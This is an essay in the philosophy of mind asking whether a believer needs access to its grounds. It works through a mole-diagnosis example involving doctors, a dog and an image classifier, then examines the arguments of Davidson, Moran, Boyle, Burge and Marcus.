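# Whether belief requires access to one's own grounds

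## The question and the argument

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true, with no suggestion of faith or doubt. Most beliefs are mundane, and we seldom think about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists among its examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what a creature or machine needs to have beliefs. Some hold that a believer must be able to see a belief as its own view of what is true and to consider reasons for holding it. If they are right, a system that can do neither has no beliefs, however accurate its output. Many theories require less, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, a survey for cognitive scientists, find that most current theories allow that infants and animals without language can have beliefs.

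### Four verdicts on a mole

Suppose a patient has a dark mole on her back, and four systems (a term that here includes people) all classify it as malignant.

One is a young dermatologist with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. If a student asks her why, she can point to features of the lesion. She learned the ABCD rule for melanoma (asymmetry, border irregularity, color variegation, diameter above six millimeters), and she can name finer structures that only the instrument shows. These features are good evidence. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 22,796 lesions in which two of the finer structures, pseudopods and shiny white structures, were highly specific to melanoma, meaning that harmless lesions seldom have them.

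Her senior colleague has looked at moles for thirty years. She glances at this one, says "malignant", and cannot say what she saw. Doctors like her are common enough. Rees, a dermatologist at Edinburgh, and his co-workers hold that accurate diagnosis of skin lesions comes mostly from pattern recognition, which doctors learn from examples rather than rules. Pham and colleagues describe a test in which 175 readers judged moles and melanomas on palms and soles, and a checklist designed for such lesions did no better than unaided pattern recognition. The skill also starts to form quickly. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, trained psychology students with no medical background on ten kinds of lesion. The students saw two images at a time, clicked on the one they took to be, say, a wart, and then saw the correct names, with no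 features pointed out. After 500 trials, 31 of the 34 students who had passed the attention checks met the experimenters' threshold of a 30% improvement in classifying lesions new to them.

Pickel, Manucy and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for canine olfactory detection of melanoma*, reported that two dogs reliably located melanoma samples hidden on the skin of healthy volunteers. *Cross detection for odor of metabolic waste between breast and colorectal cancer*, a study of other cancers, describes how a trainer teaches this kind of behavior. The dog first learns to find a toy in one of five boxes and sit in front of it, with the toy as its reward. The trainer then puts a cancer sample in the box with the toy.

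The last system is an image classifier, a neural network trained on many labeled photographs to estimate the probability of melanoma. In a prospective trial that Pham and colleagues describe, one such program flagged 96.8% of 95 melanomas. It also flagged about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanomas, so calling it "reliable" is generous. Dogs' accuracy with melanomas still growing on patients is also less certain. The example is idealized and assumes that all four are equally accurate in general and right about this mole.

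Which of them believe that the mole is malignant? Almost everyone would say the young doctor does, and most would say her senior colleague does too. People disagree about the dog. Many would say the classifier believes nothing and only outputs a number. But it is hard to say what sets the classifier apart from the senior doctor, since both learned from examples and neither can name the features that determined the answer. Jacoby and Kellman compare how people learn such categories, by giving more weight to the visual inputs that matter, with how image-classifying networks learn. If being unable to explain the answer is a reason to deny that the classifier has a belief, it seems to be a reason to deny that the senior doctor has one.

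### Representation, content and belief

Each of the four has some internal state that tends to occur with malignant moles and that drives what it does next. Such a state is usually called a representation. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, something else, and calls what they represent their content. In the example, the content is that the mole is malignant. Representations can be wrong, as when a scrub jay misremembers where its food is. Theorists disagree about how broadly to apply the term. Some apply it even to the chemical signaling of bacteria, while others first require that attributing content explain something. Tree rings are a borderline case because a forester can use them to tell a tree's age, although nothing in the tree uses them that way.

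Philosophers also call aboutness "intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the term has to do with the mind's being directed at things, which is different from intending. A memory of last week's rain has intentionality, though nobody intends anything by it.

A system can represent something without believing it. The philosopher Fred Dretske's example was a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north lies partly downward, so the magnets steer the bacterium into deeper water, away from the oxygen that would poison it. On Dretske's account the magnets represent the direction of safe water, because indicating that direction is their function. He did not think that the bacterium believes anything. For belief he wanted a whole set of such indicators, working together, partly acquired by learning and ready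 to guide behavior. (How rich the set must be he regarded as a question of terminology more than of fact.)

Even a mind that plainly has beliefs can represent something without believing it. The patient may fear that the mole is malignant, a medical student may suppose it for an exercise, and the doctor believes it. The content is the same, but the attitude differs. On one family of theories, the attitude is belief when the mind stores the representation and uses it as a premise in reasoning and planning. On another, belief depends only on what the subject does and would do, such as assenting to the statement, relying on it, and showing surprise if it turns out false. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe the role of belief in terms of what typically produces it (evidence), how it affects action, and how it interacts with other mental states. The young doctor fits all of these accounts. She books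 the excision, and she would be surprised if the laboratory reported that the mole was harmless.

None of these descriptions mentions access to one's grounds, so anyone who thinks belief requires such access has to derive that requirement from the idea of taking a content to be true.

### Causes, grounds and later justifications

"Why does she believe that?" can be a request for any of three things, and the argument is easy to misjudge if we confuse them.

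Someone who asks why a person believes something may be asking what caused the belief. Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of what it is to believe something for a reason, describes a woman called Jessie, whose brain lesion makes some beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but she has no reason for holding them.

It may be a request for a ground, a consideration that supports the content and on the basis of which the subject believes it. The support can be weak, or the subject may only think it exists. In Sylvan's example, Bobby's ground for believing that he will meet an old friend again is a message in a fortune cookie. But a belief can help cause another without being its ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* takes a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Sylvia, believes that he sees her, gets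 flustered, spills his tea and scalds his leg. He now believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause this belief, but his ground for it is the pain.

Philosophers disagree about what turns a cause into a ground, and the answer affects whether the dog has one. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, sets out four kinds of account. Causal accounts require the ground to bring about the belief in the right way. Doxastic accounts require it to seem to the subject to be a good reason. Dispositional accounts require that the subject would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. A fourth kind identifies the ground with what the subject would say in defense of the belief. The dog stops sitting when the smell is removed, which goes at least some way toward making the smell a ground on a dispositional account. On the fourth kind of account, the dog has no ground because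 it cannot say anything in defense of a belief.

A speaker may also answer the question with a justification he worked out afterwards. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he recognizes that the argument is good. But the crime was so horrible that, without the cards, his wish to see the matter closed would have kept the argument from persuading him. Lehrer thought that the lawyer still knows, thanks to the argument, that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because the cards alone fixed the belief. Whoever is right about knowledge, the lawyer can sincerely offer a sound argument that did nothing to produce his belief.

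The senior doctor could end up in a similar position. If a student presses her, she may say that the border is irregular. The border may be irregular and still not be what convinced her. (People do acquire new grounds for old beliefs, so the border could become one of hers from then on, if learning that she had misjudged it would now change her mind.) A similar problem arises with classifiers. Software can color in the parts of an image that most affected the output, and Pham and colleagues grant that such maps may expose a model that relies on an irrelevant feature of the photograph. They add that the maps do not prove that the model reached its result for a clinically valid reason.

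Whether a belief is justified is a different question from whether someone holds it. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, describes two students with equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of that evidence, and Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Anna's belief is better, but both students believe they will get an A. Similarly, many people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have long forgotten where they learned it. Philosophers argue about what, if anything, still justifies this belief, but they take for granted that these people hold it.

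When a person has no grounds for a belief, or has lost them, the usual criticism is that the belief is a poor one. The argument makes a stronger claim about the classifier, that its verdict is not a belief at all. The difference is like that in chess between throwing away the queen, which is a bad move, and knocking it over with a sleeve, which is not a move.

### The argument in five steps

Let *p* stand for any content, such as that the mole is malignant.

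1. To believe *p* is to take *p* to be true.
2. To take *p* to be true, a subject must see *p* as its own view, which might be wrong.
3. To see *p* in that way, a subject must be able to consider reasons for and against *p*.
4. A system without access to its grounds cannot consider reasons for and against *p*.
5. So a system without access to its grounds does not believe *p*.

Almost everyone accepts step 1, at least as a rough definition. Step 2 has precedents in the literature. Donald Davidson argued that a believer must grasp the possibility of error, and Marcus, in *Belief, inference, and the self-conscious mind*, holds that to have a belief is at the same time to know that one has it. When the laboratory contradicts the young doctor, for instance, she can see that she herself was mistaken, whereas a strip of litmus paper can show the wrong color but has no point of view from which it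 is mistaken.

Step 3 concerns what it is to see a content as one's own view rather than as something that merely turns up in one's head, like a tune. The proposed answer is that a view is open to question. Someone for whom nothing could count for or against *p* would have no use for the idea that *p* might be false. Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, quotes Matthew Boyle's formula that a rational subject who believes something has his "power to be persuaded by reasons" in action. The formula is about rational subjects, and Boyle (2011), in *Active belief*, likewise makes his case about "cognitively mature human beings". A claim about how belief works in mature humans does not establish that nothing else has beliefs, which the five steps require.

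Arguments of this type are also motivated by a broader thought, that beliefs are intelligent states and only speech and conscious judgment are sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne calls this idea compelling at first sight but argues that it is mistaken.

The argument is valid as long as its words keep the same meaning throughout. An opponent therefore has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning.

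### Three conditions, and two ways to read step 4

Steps 2 and 3 each place a demand on believers, and each can be accepted or rejected separately. The *ownership condition* is the claim that a believer must be able to see a content as its own view of what is true. The *grounds condition* is the claim that a believer must be able to consider or cite reasons for what it believes. A philosopher could accept the ownership condition but reject step 3 by denying that the ownership condition implies the grounds condition.

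Someone who finds both too demanding may still think that belief requires more than a bare representation. The *responsiveness condition* says that a belief must be able to change with the evidence, but it does not require the subject to think about that evidence as evidence. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that most theorists take beliefs to be more or less responsive in this way. Delusions and some religious and political convictions seem to be counterexamples. One answer is that these beliefs are responsive, but something else, such as the need to protect one's self-image, masks their responsiveness. A condition could also fall between the responsiveness condition and the grounds condition. Sylvan points out that one can treat a consideration as a reason without having the concept of a reason, which takes more than reacting to the consideration but does not require reflecting on it.

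The word "access" in step 4 is the most likely to shift in meaning. A system that lacks access to its grounds may be unable to report the grounds that actually moved it, or it may be unable to consider any reasons at all.

The senior doctor clearly cannot report her grounds, but she can still consider reasons. If the patient says that the mole has looked the same since childhood, she will weigh that, and if the laboratory finds nothing, she may change her mind. So if step 4 is about reporting, its defender must either say that she does not believe her own diagnosis or explain why her weighing of reasons does not count. For the second option, one could argue that when a person does not know what moved her, something other than the reasons she weighs settles her verdict.

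If step 4 is about an inability to consider any reasons, it is hard to dispute, since a system that can consider no reasons cannot consider those that bear on *p*. The argument still needs a defense of step 3 and evidence that the system lacks this ability, which a failure to report its grounds does not establish. The inability may be easy to show for the image classifier, because it has nothing to consider reasons with. It is harder to show for a language model, which can write out reasons for and against almost any claim and may still misreport what produced its answer.

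## Davidson's argument that a believer must grasp the possibility of error

The best-known defense of step 2, on which a believer must see a content as its own view and as possibly wrong, comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He gave it in two short essays. "Thought and Talk" appeared in 1975 (and in Portuguese as *Pensamento e Fala* (2013)). "Rational Animals" followed in 1982 and is now in Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). In both he argues for something stronger than step 2, namely that only creatures with a language can have propositional attitudes, a term that covers hoping and fearing that something is so as well as believing it. In outline:

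1. A creature that has any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitude has a language.

Only premise 2 matters for the ownership condition. A philosopher could accept it, reject premise 3, and allow that a speechless animal has beliefs if it understands that it could be wrong. None of the premises is about grounds. The senior dermatologist cannot say what she saw in the mole, but she knows she might have misjudged it, and that is the understanding Davidson requires. So even if his argument is sound, it does not support step 3, which goes from ownership to reasons.

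### Why one belief needs many others

Premise 1 is fairly safe. Anyone who is glad that a gun is loaded, or remembers that it is, believes that it is loaded. Davidson points out that someone who only wonders whether it is loaded must still believe that a gun is a weapon and a physical object that lasts for some time. He gives no fixed list of the beliefs a person needs, but he thinks there must be a great many, because a thought gets its identity from its connections to other thoughts.

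These connections already make it hard to say what an animal believes. In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat toward an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple. The dog misses this and barks up at the oak, and we naturally say he thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson replied that the oak was also the oldest tree in view, and asked whether the dog believed that the cat had gone up the oldest tree in view. He also asked whether the dog could think of the oak as a tree at all, which would seem to require beliefs about leaves, soil and growth. Davidson saw no way to settle such questions for a creature that does not speak. He did not regard this as a proof, and concluded only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

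Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, has a good answer. The dog's behavior fits several English sentences equally well, but not others, such as "the cat has turned into an acorn". We can describe his belief using all the sentences that fit together, much as we can give one temperature in different numbers on different scales. Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, likewise allows that animals have simple thoughts, though he adds that our vocabulary for reporting them is richer than anything in their behavior.

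Davidson granted that attributing beliefs to dogs successfully explains their behavior, but he thought this proved little. An observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's behavior quite well by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane. He would be wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. Davidson therefore needed a condition on belief that speakers meet and that a dog's chasing and barking do not establish.

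### The coin in the pocket

"Thought and Talk" deals with premise 2 in a few sentences. Davidson holds that a creature cannot have a belief unless it understands that it may be mistaken, which requires grasping the difference between a true belief and a false one. Seven years later he tried to support the claim with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised.

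Davidson says that something with no beliefs could be startled but not surprised. Losing a belief is not enough for surprise, because to be surprised that there is no coin in his pocket, a person must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he has come to believe, and so think that his earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief. It also involves what Davidson calls objective truth, since to think he was wrong about the coin, the person needs the idea of how things are in his pocket, whatever he believes about them.

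Davidson then claims that a creature must be open to surprises of this kind to have the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires. He means that a believer must be capable of surprise about some things, not that we think about each belief as we have it.

Ludwig agrees that surprise requires the concept of belief, but he is not convinced that belief requires surprise, a claim Davidson supports only by intuition. An all-knowing being could never be surprised, so on Davidson's view it would have no beliefs, which is an odd result. Young children present another difficulty. In one test, an experimenter shows a child a candy box, and the child says that there is candy in it. The box turns out to hold pencils. When asked what they thought was inside before it was opened, many three-year-olds answer "pencils". Some psychologists conclude that children who can already talk go through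 a stage in which they cannot recognize that they had a false belief. Even if the children only misunderstood the question, Ludwig's objection stands, because a child who has beliefs but cannot recognize that they were false at least seems possible, and Davidson's claim is about what any believer must be like.

Ludwig nevertheless accepts premise 2, for a different reason. He argues that believers are agents, and that agents have beliefs about what their actions will bring about, so they must have the concept of an action, which involves the concepts of belief, desire and intention. This seems too quick, because a dog that has learned to get a toy by sitting in front of the right box may connect the sitting with the toy without any idea that sitting is something one does because of what one believes and wants. If that connection is all Ludwig means by having the concept of an action, it is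 unclear why it should involve the concept of belief.

### How a second creature might supply the idea of truth

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson says that we get the idea that a belief can be false from interpreting other people's speech. Suppose an interpreter who is learning a language from scratch notices that a speaker accepts a certain sentence mostly when it is raining nearby. She concludes that the sentence means that it is raining. One dry morning he accepts it anyway. She can give up her translation, or keep it and suppose that he is wrong about the weather. No workable translation will make a speaker right every time, so she needs a notion of what he takes to be true, as opposed to what is true. Davidson thinks that we understand belief only through its role in interpreting speech, and that a creature that interprets nobody therefore cannot have the concept.

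"Rational Animals" offers a simpler picture, which Davidson calls triangulation. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but often not its distance. Someone free to move could take a second sighting and work out the distance. By analogy, two creatures that respond to the same object and communicate about it, with language as the baseline between them, can arrive at the idea of an object that exists independently of either of them.

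Murphy, in the course notes *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with two monkeys that are vulnerable to lions. Each screams when it sees a lion and learns to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion, by climbing a tree. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a mistake. A lone monkey that made the same mistake might find the result very unpleasant, but on Davidson's view it could not think that it had made a mistake.

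Davidson acknowledges a gap in this argument. It requires that communication be the only way to get the idea of objective truth, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He adds that he cannot think of another way to get the idea.

Ludwig, one of Davidson's critics, suggests that a creature could use the concept of error to correct its own past beliefs in the light of new evidence, or to explain why another animal is barking at the wrong tree. Roskies, in the 2015 paper *Davidson on Believers*, sees no reason why triangulation should require speech rather than some other joint activity. She also objects that a creature must already see its partner as part of an external world before the partner can help it form the idea of one. It is also hard to say what the second monkey contributes. Two monkeys that respond differently to a lion have only disagreed. The lion's presence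 makes one of them wrong, but it could make a lone monkey wrong too. Davidson would answer that the lone monkey cannot understand that it is wrong. That may be so, but he would then need to explain how a second monkey gives the first the idea of being wrong and not just of being different.

### Three readings of "concept of belief"

Roskies's main complaint is that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes Davidson's argument work.

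It might mean a full *theory of mind*, the ability to explain other people's actions by their mental states, including false beliefs. Psychologists look for this with a false-belief test. A child watches a puppet put a toy in a basket and leave. Someone then moves the toy to a box, and the child is asked where the puppet will look for it. Children under about four tend to choose the box, where the toy is now. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs. If the test does measure theory of mind, premise 2 is false on this reading.

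Some psychologists reply that the test demands too much language and self-control. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon instead measured how long fifteen-month-olds looked at a scene. The infants looked longer when a person's search did not fit her false belief about where a toy was. If they understand false belief, premise 3 is the false one, since they have very little language. Roskies concludes that the evidence refutes the argument either way. She mentions work by Susan Carey, unpublished at the time, that questions how to interpret some of the findings in this field, but her dilemma does not depend on the infant results, because she can fall back on those for three-year-olds.

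Premises 2 and 3 could both be true if children acquire the concept of belief along with language, at around two, but keep failing the standard test for other reasons, such as difficulty in holding back the answer they know to be true. This explanation is speculative, but it means that the developmental evidence counts against Davidson's argument without refuting it.

Roskies doubts that Davidson had anything so elaborate in mind. His remarks on objective truth suggest a much weaker reading, on which a creature has the concept of belief if it understands that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. She relies on an experiment Karen Wynn published in 1992, in which infants as young as five months saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions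 in monkeys and apes. Roskies infers that infants and animals can register when the world differs from their picture of it, and that premise 3 is therefore false on the weak reading.

On an intermediate reading, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to oneself and others, without necessarily passing a false-belief test. If attributing any state with content is enough, some animals seem to qualify. Roskies cites work by Brian Hare and colleagues in which low-ranking primates went for food only when a dominant one could not see it. If the states must be beliefs, she finds no compelling evidence that animals attribute them, though she thinks the infants Onishi and Baillargeon studied may. Her main objection here is that Davidson never explains why a creature would need this ability to believe something.

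She concludes that the premises are all true only if the meaning shifts from one to another, which makes the argument invalid. This diagnosis seems right. A believer might well need some sense that things may not be as it takes them to be, and a full theory of mind might well need language, but a believer could have that sense without having a full theory of mind. However, her claim that the argument is unsound on every reading goes somewhat further than her evidence. On the demanding version of the intermediate reading, she has shown that Davidson lacks a defense of his premises, but not that either is false.

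In a published commentary on Roskies's paper, a philosopher largely agrees with her. The commentator adds that Premise 3 would hold if having any concept required language, but that some accounts attribute concepts to infants who do not yet speak, and these accounts better explain how children first acquire concepts. The commentator allows that the concept of belief matters for reflection, as when a person recognizes one of her own states as a belief or justifies what she did, but distinguishes such reflection from simply believing something.

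Roskies makes the related point that a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. This point is weaker than it looks, because two things can each require the other, as buying and selling do. Davidson thought that a creature acquires belief and the concept of belief together.

### Being surprised and thinking that one was wrong

Wynn's infants are the most awkward case for Davidson, because he made surprise the mark of a believer and they look surprised. Whether they count as believers by his test depends on what surprise is. When a man picks up a nearly empty carton of milk that he takes to be full, his arm flies up. The carton did not match his expectation, and his grip adjusts at once. A moment later he may think, "I thought that was full." He may instead think only "it's empty", which is a thought about the carton, or he may go on with his breakfast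 without either thought.

Roskies describes how an infant could form an image of two toys behind the screen, compare it with what it sees, and let what it sees prevail. She is willing to call this a concept of the difference between belief and reality. But an infant could compare the image with the scene and correct it without representing the image as something it had believed. Longer looking is evidence that the infants registered the mismatch, but it doesn't show whether they had this further thought. Davidson's definition of surprise requires that thought, so the infants may not have been surprised in his sense.

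This answer makes Davidson's claim that every believer must be open to surprise less obvious. The claim seems obvious if surprise only requires changing one's mind when contrary facts turn up, since any belief about pockets or coins can run into such facts. If surprise requires more than that, some believers may not be capable of it. The child with the candy box said that there was candy inside, saw the pencils and changed her view, but if her answer to the last question is a fair guide, she never noticed that she had been wrong. It would be strange to deny for that reason that she ever believed there was candy in the box.

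### Changes in belief and changes in the world

Roger Fellows thinks that Davidson's conclusion is right but that the argument for it fails. In *Animal Belief*, Fellows imagines a dog, Fido, who rushes up to a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. He grants that the best explanation may be that Fido believed it was a bone, but denies that this gives us a reason to credit Fido literally with the belief.

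In the journal version, *Animal Belief* (2000), Fellows says that a believer must be able to distinguish its true beliefs from its false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. Suppose that Fido goes back to where he thinks he left a bone and finds nothing. Either someone has taken the bone, or he has the wrong spot and it was never there. To tell these apart, it seems, he would have to consider what he would have found if he had looked earlier. Fellows holds that thinking about what would have happened requires language, and that settling on a belief does too.

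Beisecker replied in *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002). He calls Davidson's defense of his premises "overly compressed and unconvincing", finds that Fellows has not repaired it, and doubts that the concept of belief deserves the special importance that both men give it. The doubt seems justified in Fido's case. A dog that cannot tell whether its bone was stolen or it misremembered the spot lacks a useful ability, but people are often in the same position with their keys, and we do not conclude that they had no belief about where the keys were. Fellows would say that people could at least raise the question. Adults could, but he still has to show that every believer needs the ability to think about its own beliefs.

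### Correcting a response and knowing that it was wrong

Davidson later stopped relying on surprise, as Couto (2022) notes in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, and based his argument on the concept of belief itself. This version is harder to answer with experiments. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and they do better after adults seem to correct them. Some philosophers see this as a simple awareness of error that comes before language. Davidson replied that training changes what a creature is disposed to do but need not give it the idea that its earlier behavior was incorrect. He wrote that toilet training a child or a dog is "like fixing a bathtub so it ...".

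Couto thinks this makes Davidson a skeptic about animal minds, who held only that we can never confirm that a speechless creature has beliefs, because we could always explain its behavior in other ways. That position would be more cautious and much less useful to anyone who wants to show that a system has no beliefs. It is also hard to reconcile with the essays. Davidson describes explaining the behavior of speechless creatures by attributing attitudes to them while recognizing that they "do not actually have propositional attitudes", and he ends by saying that only communicators are rational.

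Davidson was surely right that beliefs can be false. This gives some reason to expect a believer to be sensitive to error, at least to the extent that its beliefs tend to change when things turn out otherwise. (How far animals' beliefs do this is a question for experiments.) It is less clear that the believer must also think that it was wrong. "Thought and Talk" is most successful at explaining why an interpreter needs the idea of error to attribute beliefs to someone else. A patient can have a fever without having the concept of one, even though a doctor needs the concept to diagnose it. Davidson thought belief was different because he held that only an interpreter of others can have beliefs. His critics deny this, and the examples of the coin and the triangle don't give them much reason to change their minds.

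## Belief as one's own answer to a question

Davidson defended the ownership condition by asking what it takes to interpret someone else. Other philosophers defend it from the believer's own position, and their case is stronger. When someone asks for your opinion on a topic, you usually think about the topic rather than search for clues to what your opinion is. These philosophers conclude that a belief is a person's own answer to a question, and that she must therefore be able to recognize it as hers. Unlike Davidson's account, theirs also links owning a view to considering reasons for it, because we can ask anyone who gives an answer why she gives that one.

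### Finding out what you think by looking at the world

The standard example comes from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, quoted in *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review essay on self-knowledge. Evans says that if someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to exactly the same things as he would if asked whether there will be one. He would think about alliances and armies, say, and not about himself. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because we seem to look straight through the question about our belief to the question about the world.

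This is puzzling, because the two questions have different subjects. War may be coming even if I don't expect it. To find out whether my neighbor expects a war, I could ask him or check whether he has been stocking up on canned food. I couldn't learn his opinion by studying troop movements, so why should I be able to learn mine that way?

The American philosopher Richard Moran answers that when I ask myself what I believe, I am normally making up my mind. If my thinking about the reasons determines what I believe, then when I conclude that war is likely, I come to believe it, and I can say that I believe it without checking whether I do. A woman's therapist, by contrast, might convince her from the way she behaves that she believes her brother betrayed her. When she considers whether he did, she finds no reason to think so. She may be right that she has the belief, but she knows about it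 much as she might know about someone else's, and thinking about her brother doesn't change it. Moran would say she is alienated from it.

Boyle illustrates this with an expert on world affairs who says that she has just judged war to be likely, that people's judgments usually express their beliefs, and that she therefore has good evidence that she believes war is likely. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, quotes Boyle's reaction: he would ask "to speak to the believer herself", not to her biographer.

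But the method may create a new belief instead of revealing one that was already there, as Gertler (2011) objects in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*. Suppose a colleague asks whether you think the library is open on a public holiday. You have never considered this, but you think for a second and say yes. Your answer expresses an opinion you have just formed. Moran can accept this, since he thinks that we are making up our minds. But it means transparency is better evidence about what happens when someone asks us a question than about the many beliefs that nobody asks about.

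There may also be a simpler explanation of transparency. Roessler points out that someone who interviews the expert wants to learn about the prospects of war, and treats her more as a witness than as a psychological case. So it is not surprising that she thinks about armies. If this is part of the explanation, transparency is partly due to why people ask each other for their opinions, and we can infer less from it about what belief is.

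### Answering for a belief

A more direct argument starts from how we treat people's beliefs. When we ask someone "What makes you think there are rabbits in the garden?", we want a ground and not just a cause, and if she mistook a squirrel for a rabbit, we expect her to drop the belief. Roessler, in *Perceptual knowledge and the ‘activity’ of belief*, quotes the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's definition of this kind of responsibility, which says that a person is answerable for something if others can rightly ask for "the reasons, if any" for which she does it. Hieronymi holds that people are answerable in this way for everything they believe, for example that the butler did it.

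In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, Boyle calls the beliefs of rational creatures "acts of reason" in their own right, and he holds that a belief is an answer the person is still giving. He rejects the view that we are answerable only for judging, an event that occurs when we finish deliberating and that leaves a belief behind. Suppose an engineer convinced a man ten years ago that a bridge was unsafe, and the man has since learned that the engineer was a fraud. If he still believes the bridge is unsafe and we ask him why, the engineer's word explains how the belief began, but he can no longer offer it as a reason, because we are asking what he thinks supports the claim now.

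Koziolek finds the phrase "act of reason" ambiguous. It may mean that a person exercises her rational capacities in believing something, or that believing is itself an activity that goes on in time, like deliberating. He accepts only that the first may be true. The first reading is enough for the ownership condition, which does not depend on whether people are doing anything with their beliefs while they sleep.

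Beliefs based on perception are harder to fit into this account. J. L. Austin observed that someone who finds signs of a pig has evidence that there is one around, but once she sees the pig in plain view, the question is settled and she no longer needs evidence. If we ask her why she thinks there is a pig, she will say, "I can see it." Roessler argues that this answers the question by explaining how she knows, and need not give a reason for which she believes it. Some philosophers reply that her seeing the pig is also a reason. Roessler responds that even if it is, she could not have used it to make up her mind, because anyone who recognizes that she sees a pig already believes that there is one.

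He therefore separates two claims that defenders of the account tend to conflate. The weaker claim is that a rational person would not hold a belief unless she took it to be in good order. The stronger claim is that she takes it to be in good order because she has assessed, or could assess, the reasons for it. The pig example is a problem only for the stronger claim.

This distinction helps with the case of the senior dermatologist. She cannot lay out the evidence for her diagnosis, but she can at least say that she knows a melanoma when she sees one, which is a reasonable answer from someone with her experience. She would also withdraw the diagnosis if she learned that the lamp in her office had been distorting colors. She therefore meets the weaker requirement, and the belief is recognizably hers.

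### Burge on reviewing one's own reasons

In the 1990s the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued for a link between reasons and self-knowledge. He used the term *critical reasoning* for reasoning in which people evaluate their own reasons and attitudes as such. For example, a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty might notice that her opinion rests on the word of one witness, remember catching him in a lie, and decide that she should not be so sure. To do this she must think about her own opinion and what it rests on.

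Burge argued that such thoughts must normally amount to knowledge. If the juror were usually wrong about what she believed, or right only by luck, her review would give her no good reason to change anything, since she might be correcting opinions she did not have. The review must also bear directly on the opinion. If she finds that another juror's opinion is badly supported, she still has to persuade him, but if she finds this about her own, she immediately has a reason to give it up. People do reason critically, so they must normally know their own attitudes in a way that gives them an immediate reason to change any they find badly supported.

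This is a strong argument about critical reasoners, but it does not show that every believer reasons critically. Burge objects to over-intellectual accounts of the mind and thinks that animals and small children have beliefs they cannot review.

Drawing a conclusion from several premises requires thinking them together. In *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*, Marcus makes the broader claim that thinking them together consists in attributing those thoughts to one and the same self. Marcus's *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind* gives an example of how a thinker can fail to do this. A father finds money missing from his wallet. He knows that his son has stolen before and that nobody else had the opportunity. He would normally conclude that his son is stealing again, but if he finds the idea too painful and represses it, he will not put the facts together.

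Marcus is right that having all the premises somewhere in one's head is not enough, but it is less clear that a thought about oneself brings them together. Two premises might combine simply because the same process of reasoning can draw on both. If something keeps them apart, the thought that both are mine will not help unless it can combine with each of them, and then we need to explain what makes that combination possible.

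### Moore's paradox and the step to self-knowledge

The most ambitious argument for the ownership condition begins with an odd kind of sentence that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed, such as "The subway is safe, but I don't believe that the subway is safe." Both halves can be true at once, since the subway may be safe while I doubt it. You could sensibly say the same about me ("it's safe, but he doesn't believe it"), and I could say it about myself last year, but I cannot sensibly assert it about myself now. This is *Moore's paradox*. A common explanation is that anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the speaker denies in the second half of the sentence the belief she conveyed in the first.

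Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, thinks that the oddity points to something about belief itself. His argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who believes *p* is able to assert *p* honestly.
2. Anyone who is able to assert *p* honestly is able to avow the belief, which means to say with authority, and without relying on evidence, that she believes *p*.
3. Anyone who is able to avow the belief that *p* knows that she believes *p*.

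It follows that anyone who believes *p* knows that she believes it. Marcus therefore requires more of a believer than Davidson, who required only that she have the concept of belief.

He uses "able" broadly. Hector is able to ace a logic exam even if he can't do it while bees are swarming around him. Similarly, paralysis or fear may stop a believer from speaking without removing her ability to say what she thinks. In this sense of "able", the first premise is plausible for adults. If you told me that Alma believes something but wondered how she could possibly say so, I would assume you were asking what was stopping her.

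For the second premise, Marcus imagines someone who says that the subway is safe. When a listener asks whether she really believes that, she replies, "oh, do I? I hadn't realized". We would no longer think that she had asserted anything. To assert something, she must know that she is putting it forward as what she believes. The third premise rests on the claim that a person can act on a fact only if she knows it. Suppose a woman hears that people who share one of her beliefs tend to do well on a certain dating site. Her having that belief can then be her reason for signing up, so she must know that she has it.

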